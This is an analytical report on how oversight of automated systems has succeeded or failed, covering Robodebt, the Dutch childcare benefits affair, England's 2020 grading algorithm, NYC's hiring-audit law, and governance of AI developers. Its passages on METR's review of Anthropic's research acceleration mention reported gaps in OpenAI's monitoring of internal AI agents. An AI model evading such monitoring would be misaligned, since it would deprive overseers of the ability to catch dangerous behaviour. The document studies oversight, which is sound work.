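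### Appeals that fixed one debt at a time

People could also appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. DHS could have appealed these rulings to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, it recalculated the debt of the person who had won and kept using averaging for everybody else. It could do this more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

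The tribunal was independent, understood the law and could cancel a debt. It did what an appeal body should do for the people who came before it. But it heard only from people who had worked out what had happened to them, which was nearly impossible to do from the department's documents, and it could not stop the next 20,000 letters from being sent.

DSS eventually asked a law firm for advice, and in August 2018 received a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. It never asked for a final version. The scheme continued for another 15 months, until two people took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, DHS reduced the debt to nil to try to end the proceedings. But its lawyers persuaded it to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case in November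 2019 and stopped raising debts on that basis. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many in response to a particular failure. It said that departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not, and that the tribunal's successor should publish important welfare decisions. It also recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation. The commission suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving it the power to stop a system.

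### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A court ended Robodebt, but Dutch courts contributed for years to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits. A parent who had missed a small payment or a signature could lose the benefit for the whole year. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed.

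A risk model scored applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of whether applicants were Dutch nationals was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. They therefore could not tell whether there was a good reason to suspect the applicant.

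People inside and outside the tax administration knew that parents were suffering an injustice. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer, wrote in a memo in March 2017 that the administration had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, for 232 families, but could not order it. The highest administrative court could have ended the harsh repayments, but it upheld them until October 2019. Politicians had been demanding tougher enforcement since a fraud scandal in 2013, and few who could relax the rules wanted to seem lenient.

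Better review of the risk scores would not have been enough. The 232 families came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used, and the all-or-nothing rule applied to parents regardless of how the tax administration had selected them. A reviewer who corrected every faulty score would still have been enforcing a disproportionate penalty. Reviewing individual cases can't fix a bad rule unless the reviewer can challenge the rule itself.

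### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools, the British government told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the national pattern of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual's algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and on teachers' rankings of their students. Its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The Royal Statistical Society also volunteered to review the method, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the society, according to the EDPS. Some secrecy was defensible, because a school that knew the formula could have worked out its students' grades early. Still, a statistician who has signed such an agreement can advise the regulator but is not free to warn anyone else. In July 2020 the House of Commons Education Committee urged Ofqual to publish the model in time for scrutiny,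 but Ofqual did not publish it until results day.

The government abandoned the algorithm within four days and let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the press exposed it. One difference is that every student could see her teacher's grade beside the algorithm's and knew immediately if she had lost a university place, while few welfare recipients could tell how the department had calculated their debts. Hundreds of thousands of families also received their results on the same morning, so the complaints came all at once.

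A 2021 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had not shown their methods to a wide enough range of experts. It also concluded that the task was inherently very difficult, since all four UK nations withdrew their calculated grades. An advisory group with a veto might therefore have found no acceptable algorithm to approve. But before the results came out, the group could still have forced ministers to choose between stable national results and fairness to individual students.

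### OpenAI's board and its successors

The people who oversee AI developers may have the legal power to stop a company and still be unable to use it. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

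Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board depended on Altman for information about the conduct it was supposed to oversee. The law firm WilmerHale, hired by the new board, viewed the dispute differently. It examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman but had not acted over concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't compare the firm's evidence with Toner's account.

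In 2024 OpenAI gave a safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the authority to delay the release of a model. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and could halt a release. This power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because employees are less likely to revolt over a month's delay. But the committee too needs someone inside the company to tell it when a model is dangerous.

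Anthropic has tried to protect its overseers from financial pressure. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, own no stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. They can therefore act against investors' wishes, at least for a time. Anthropic also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics complained in 2024 that it had not said how large. This fail-safe is sensible if trustees prove incompetent, but shareholders might also use it against trustees who were doing their job. OpenAI's experience suggests that the trust's strength would become clear only if the trustees opposed something that staff and investors badly wanted.

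### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither a board nor a trust can judge a safety claim well if all its information comes from management. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has examined some of Anthropic's claims against the company's internal data. In May 2026, its reviewers reported that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). They objected, for instance, to a staff survey because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse.

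A longer investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research followed from August to October 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

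METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted some 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not receive access to them.

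Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They thought AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, but described that figure as very uncertain.

The main dispute concerned Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from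 the models in use in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A measurement this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The disagreement is about what a company should tell the public when its best estimate is almost at a threshold it set for itself. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that the public one sounded more certain.

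Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

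Anthropic's reason is serious, since a safety review that speeds up a race between developers could do harm. But any company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence involved. METR's report on an earlier pilot with four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. That report covered a different question, however, and evidence about how to make research faster is probably more valuable to a competitor.

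There are reasons both to trust METR's judgement and to doubt it. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice in one year. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the work. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

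The findings may have influenced Anthropic. On 10 November, five days after METR published them, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. But Cotra notes that Anthropic had already said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it might have announced this anyway. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny.

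### Access, authority and a route for bad news

All of these reviewers were formally separate from the people they examined, but they differed greatly in what they could see, publish and stop.

| Reviewer | Who decided what it saw | Who controlled what it published | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman, on Robodebt | Largely the departments | The Ombudsman, after comments from officials | Nothing |
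| Appeals tribunal, on Robodebt | The department and the person appealing | The tribunal, which did not publish first-level rulings | One debt at a time |
| Royal commission, on Robodebt | The commission, by legal compulsion | The commission | Nothing, as the scheme had ended |
| METR, on Anthropic | Anthropic, which could refuse requests | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Nothing |

The reviewer with the best access came too late to protect anyone. It might help to give similar powers to a reviewer while a system is still running. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Companies that expect subpoenas might write less down. Anthropic let METR see its records voluntarily, and might share less if it expected Congress to obtain everything it showed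 METR.

A reviewer needs confidence as well as good information. The Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice before it published and could have asked outside lawyers which opinion was right, but it would have needed the confidence to confront two departments and their ministers. Formal independence protects a reviewer from dismissal, but it does less to stop the reviewer from wanting to keep a working relationship with the organisation under review.

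Bad news also has to reach someone who can act on it and cannot easily ignore it. Palmen's memo went to managers who would have had to admit a mistake, and the paper that reached cabinet no longer included the lawyers' warning about Robodebt. A hospital could guard against this by sending serious objections to the board in the objector's own words, with a deadline for a written reply. Managers might then discourage staff from objecting in writing, so the board would also need to talk to staff without their managers present.

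### The missing successes

Inquiries usually follow disasters, which makes their lessons hard to generalise. Suppose 1,000 organisations use automated systems, ten of them have scandals, and inquiries find that managers at nine of the ten had ignored a warning. Whether scandals were more likely where managers ignored warnings depends on how often managers did so at the other 990 organisations, which the inquiries did not examine. If they did so at 900, a scandal was about as likely with an ignored warning as without one. If they did so at only 99, a scandal was roughly 74 times as likely with an ignored warning.

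Hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who searches 958,000 documents will probably find a worried email, and it will look more important than it did when it arrived among a hundred others. The Robodebt warnings were much stronger than a worried email, since they came from the department's own lawyers and concerned whether the scheme was legal.

Successful oversight leaves less to investigate, but one case in Amsterdam is well documented. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and hoped it would be fairer than the systems behind earlier Dutch scandals. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an account based on unusual access to the project. Testers found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality too often. The developers adjusted it, and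 the city ran a pilot on real applications. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often and did no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

Amsterdam had tested the model against its own caseworkers before relying on it, and the alderman responsible had the authority to end the project. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from early on, but its role was only advisory, and the city went ahead with the pilot anyway. Stopping was also relatively easy, because the model had not yet replaced anyone or become the basis for hundreds of thousands of debts. When most of the people in the Robodebt inquiry had to decide whether to stop, admitting the mistake already meant refunding the money.

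## Field studies of AI governance in firms and of mandatory audits

To learn how many organisations are as careful as Amsterdam was with Smart Check, researchers have interviewed developers, surveyed executives, searched company reports and checked whether employers obeyed an audit law. Most of this work records what organisations say or publish about their oversight, and very little measures what happened to the people affected.

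### Inside the companies that build AI

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers efforts to make systems fair, transparent, private and safe. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies of this kind.

Studies from 2019 to 2022 found little organised work on AI governance in firms. Many developers did not think fairness or transparency had anything to do with their jobs. Those who found bias in a model often did so by accident or after outsiders complained. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist staff, routine fairness tests, standard documentation and internal audits.

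Some of this apparent progress may only reflect differences in who took part, because most comparisons over time involve different people at different companies. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is their impression and not a measurement of what their companies did.

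The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams are short of staff and often have to fit their tests into a schedule others set, which leaves time only for a superficial check. Managers resist fixes that would cost money or delay a launch.

Many of the people who do this work also lack the training for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another, developers tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' sex from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other facts, such as a career break or the name of a school.

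Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents could become "symbolic compliance" if they don't influence what companies release. They cite Edelman's work on employment law and Waldman's on privacy as precedents. Some companies, for example, now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. This keeps employees writing documentation, but it could encourage them to value the document over the test it describes, as one would expect from Power's account of auditing. A few companies have set up boards to review algorithms, but these often lack clear authority.

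Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 people each. Only two papers reported controlled experiments. Interviews can show why a team skipped a test, but they can't establish whether the test would have helped. Suppose a company finds that teams with a fairness checklist release less biased models than teams without one. The checklist may have helped, or teams with more time and skill may have been more likely to adopt it. To find out, the company could give the checklist to a random half of its teams and have outsiders test every team's models.

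The interviewees may also be unrepresentative, since people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Few papers looked specifically at generative AI, so the findings may not apply to the companies that now build the most capable models.

### Policies on paper and in use

Surveys and searches of company documents cover far more organisations than interviews can. In *Doing versus saying*, Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives at large firms in the United States and Europe. Only a small minority of the firms had put responsible AI practices into wide use. Firms under social pressure were more likely to design policies than to implement them, while firms under competitive pressure showed the opposite pattern. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy, but the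 findings are associations and rely on executives' descriptions of their own firms.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies around the world. A language model read their public documents and recorded a practice only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

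| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal registry of its AI models | 2.7% |

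The practices at the bottom of the table are closer to daily control than those at the top, which are easy to announce. A company without a registry of its models may struggle to find every product that contains a faulty one. But the table measures disclosure, and companies have more reason to disclose some practices than others. Investors expect annual reports to cover board committees, and few ask about model registries. A company could keep a good registry and never mention it, so the true gap between strategy and control may be smaller than the one in the table.

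Among the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a human-oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the rest. Companies that assess their systems may well supervise them more carefully, but the difference could also arise because these companies publish longer reports.

Asking executives directly avoids this problem, but they may overstate how well their organisations do. AAA-ICDR's *The AI Governance Gap* summarises a 2026 survey of 500 senior legal and business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million, run by an institute of the American Arbitration Association. Most of the organisations (87%) had formal AI policies, but only 22% of leaders said their governance worked well in practice. Another 56% described good structures that people followed inconsistently.

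Governance was also less common after launch. It covered development and testing at 72% of organisations, monitoring after launch at 44%, and retiring a system at only 4%. Only a third had a clear process for reporting problems with a system to someone who could deal with them. Many of these organisations might therefore not notice if a model got worse after launch.

Only 6% of the leaders named adequate resources as the factor that most separates effective from ineffective governance, and AAA-ICDR concludes that the failure is not about resources. But the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review describe severe shortages of staff and time. Both groups could be answering accurately. If nearly every organisation is short of staff, staffing won't distinguish those with effective governance from the rest, even though more staff would help all of them. An executive who approved the budget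 may also think it more generous than an engineer who has three days to test a model does.

None of the leaders had to prove that their governance worked. Only 22% were very confident that they could produce enough evidence of their decisions for a regulator, auditor or court.

### Government agencies

Governments have had similar trouble with their own rules. In 2023, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined two US executive orders and a statute on federal agencies' use of AI. Using public information, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. They also looked at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

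Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, but they were also required to publish it. Disclosure has since improved. In December 2024 the government reported more than 1,700 uses of AI at 37 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total. Outsiders can use the longer inventory to find systems to examine, but they can't learn from it whether anyone controls those systems.

City & State (2026) reported in August on a new audit of New York City's AI governance by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. By April, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations he made in 2023. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But some of the assessments were voluntary, and the city relied heavily on agencies to report which tools they used, so an agency could avoid attention by leaving a tool off its list.

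### What New York City's hiring audits measure

The city requires more of private employers under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses certain tools to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Applicants may ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

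The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely for discrimination.

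Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, which would push vendors to make fairer ones.

To make that choice, applicants would need to know, besides the ratio, whether the people a tool recommends are good at the job and whether recruiters without the tool would be fairer. Someone who sees a ratio of 0.85 might choose a human reviewer who is more biased than the software. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. In the published audits, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

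### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University checked whether employers were following the law a few months after it took effect. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

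The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time had published 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it without knowing about the law. Some may have been looking for an auditor, or may have emailed notices to applicants instead of posting them online. Others may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, commissioned one and kept it private, or decided that the law did not cover their tool.

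That last possibility is especially important for human oversight. The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying only on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that has a recruiter look at every application can say that the score is just one factor among several and skip the audit, even if another company has to audit the same tool.

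A recruiter's presence therefore has the same kind of legal effect as a reviewer's under Article 22 of the GDPR. Nobody has to show that she relies on the score as little as the employer claims. An employer could sincerely but wrongly believe that its staff were in charge, as the experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from the problem that outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that violate it, because they don't know how many employers it covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that employer's behavior, but this helped applicants only if its recruiters were fairer than its software.

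The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half of the audits include a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and only two of the other 50 do, about 95% of the published audits will have no ratio below 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation if it withholds the result, but publishing might help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, which could cost far more.

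The study can't prove that this happened. The employers that published audits may have had the best tools, and the sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. But an applicant who looked only at the published audits would have had little reason to think hiring software was biased, whether or not it was.

### The state's audit of the city

A regulator could find out much more than students can if it investigates. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. Auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and posed as members of the public with complaints. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

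The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect hotline would have had limited value, because applicants who never receive a notice seldom know that software has scored them.

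The department had also reviewed 32 companies whose published audits appeared in lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and the data used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

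This is unusually direct evidence of oversight that existed mostly on paper, because two reviewers examined the same material and one found far more. But potential violations may not be actual ones. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that should have published one and hadn't. The reviewers also checked whether companies had followed the audit rules, not whether their tools discriminated.

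The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The resource constraint is a fair point, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, because an agency that waits for complaints and receives hardly any would see little evidence even if violations were widespread. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond those people complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's office concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

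The two accounts of the audit come from firms that may gain if employers worry about enforcement. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that offers bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. However, the accounts agree on the main findings.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More staff would help the department check audits properly but would not settle which tools the law covers.

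### What newer laws change

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions, and has banned uses that discriminate, according to National Law Review (2026). Unlike New York City's audit law, which requires employers to publish a number, the Illinois law makes some results illegal. But applicants still have to discover that they were discriminated against, which is hard without the kind of figures an audit would provide, so the two laws would work better together than either does alone.

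New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. If the researchers can get employers' hiring records, they might learn whether the audit law has made any difference.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Putting the duty on developers solves one problem with the New York law. Most employers lease their hiring tools, so an employer's auditor usually can't examine the vendor's model or its training data, but a developer can give its auditor access to both. Developers will probably also find it harder to claim that the law doesn't apply to them. Unlike METR's work at Anthropic, an audit required by law doesn't depend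 on the developer's invitation.

How much these audits achieve will depend on what auditors have to test. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety policy, the developer can pass by writing a weaker policy. Audits would be much more useful if auditors could test the models and publish what they find. An experiment in India suggests that who pays the auditors also matters a great deal.

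### Who pays the auditor

Evidence on whether mandatory audits improve AI systems is scarce, but researchers have studied audits and compliance programmes in other fields for decades. The clearest experiment was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to commission yearly environmental audits and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

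The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, with about half randomly chosen for the new system. In that group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to see whether the auditors had reported them honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. A clean audit was therefore almost useless as evidence of compliance. Out of every 100 factories, auditors would pass about 93, and at least 52 of those would be over the limit. A pass lowered the chance that a factory was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

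Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the most polluting ones made the largest cuts. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of these improvements was due to random assignment, the fee or the repeated measurements.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a related pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the same auditor had visited the factory before. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the factories may partly explain these results. But the finding about repeat visits gives some support to Laux's proposal to rotate auditors.

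New York City's employers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, so they have a similar chance to reward leniency. The city could assign the auditors and have a second auditor recalculate some of the impact ratios. That would catch false arithmetic and missing groups, but not misleading data from the employer, because the second auditor would get the same answer from the same records. In Gujarat the engineers could take a fresh sample of smoke. The closest equivalent in hiring would be to get the applicants' records directly from the vendor or to send the tool invented applications.

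Two other differences could weaken the effect. Gujarat had a legal limit and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it, so an honest report could have consequences. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so an employer could publish an honest ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Employers can also claim that no audit is due because a recruiter makes the decision, whereas a factory can't easily deny that it has a chimney. More honest audits would give employers with biased tools even more reason to make that claim.

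The city could run a similar trial by assigning auditors at random to half of the employers it covers, then having one outside team test every employer's tool two years later. But it would need far more employers than the 18 whose audits the researchers found, so it would first have to write a definition that is harder for employers to avoid.

### Promises and inspections

Many of the surveyed companies have promised to govern AI well, though no law requires them to. Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep such promises, using records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. During that period, the Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. Plants that took part were in effect committing to police themselves.

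Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves if inspectors kept a close watch on them and their competitors. Firms were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

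The study was observational, and inspectors may have watched some plants more closely for reasons that also affected how those plants behaved. Still, it suggests that an AI strategy in an annual report is better evidence of good practice where a regulator regularly checks the company's systems. Few AI companies face comparable inspections. The result for plants with poor records is more worrying, because the companies that most need to improve may be the least likely to keep a promise to do so.

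It also complicates a hopeful finding from Deng and colleagues. Many practitioners said that the prospect of regulation helped them get money and staff for responsible AI, even before any law took effect. If AI companies behave like these plants, that support may fade unless inspectors come.

### Which diversity measures changed who became a manager

In a 2006 article, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested whether workplaces had more women and Black people in management after adopting compliance structures of the kind Edelman described. They combined survey data on when 708 private workplaces adopted each measure with the workforce figures those employers filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002.

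Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made particular people responsible for progress, through a committee, a full-time member of staff or a plan with goals. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%, compared with about 27% for Black women and 12% for Black men. If white women had held 20% of management jobs, a 19% rise in the odds would take them to about 23%. Training and mentoring also had more effect where someone was responsible for results.

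Employers did not adopt these measures at random, so those that set up committees may already have been more determined to change. Kalev and her colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences between employers as an explanation. It does not rule out changes within an employer, such as a new chief executive who both appointed a committee and promoted more women.

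The closest lesson for AI is that a company should probably make someone answerable for results before it spends heavily on training. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, 31% of companies reported training staff to work with AI, twice the share that said they could trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation. The comparison is loose because this training was not mainly about bias, but the lesson is consistent with the experiments on reviewers, in which trained physicians still accepted flawed advice.

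A committee may find it harder to take responsibility for the safety of AI than for diversity. A diversity committee could count the women in management and ask each department why it had promoted so few. The ethics committee at BetterTogether can't count the patients a tool has harmed unless someone tracks their outcomes, and it may not understand the tool well enough to ask the right questions. A committee that can't measure safety may end up checking only that the paperwork is complete.

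Kalev and her colleagues could separate the effects of committees from those of training only because federal law had required employers to report the makeup of their workforces in the same form for three decades. No such record exists for the errors of hiring tools or medical AI. If regulators required companies to report these errors every year, along with the date each form of oversight began, researchers could start to find out which committees and audits reduce them.

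## Survey experiments on whether oversight makes people trust AI

Patients and job applicants seldom see figures on a system's errors and are more likely to hear that a doctor or an official checks its results. Researchers have studied how people respond to such statements, mostly through experiments that randomly vary descriptions of imaginary hospitals and agencies. Many of these experiments test whether people trust AI more when they hear that a human is involved, but very few test whether they trust it more when the human does a better job.

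### Visas and parking permits in Britain

*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2019 with 2,143 people in the UK. In a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several features. Because each feature is set at random, researchers can estimate how much it changes the chance that people pick an option, averaged over the other features.

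In this experiment, each participant compared five pairs of AI systems for deciding work visa applications and five pairs for deciding applications for residents' parking permits. The share of the decision made by administrators ranged from none to 75%. The systems also differed in accuracy, cost, openness and whether applicants could appeal. In the parking task, some participants read that officials had little discretion over who got a permit, and the rest read that officials had a lot.

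The table shows how far each change raised or lowered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Administrators make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
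| Information about the algorithm is not available | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

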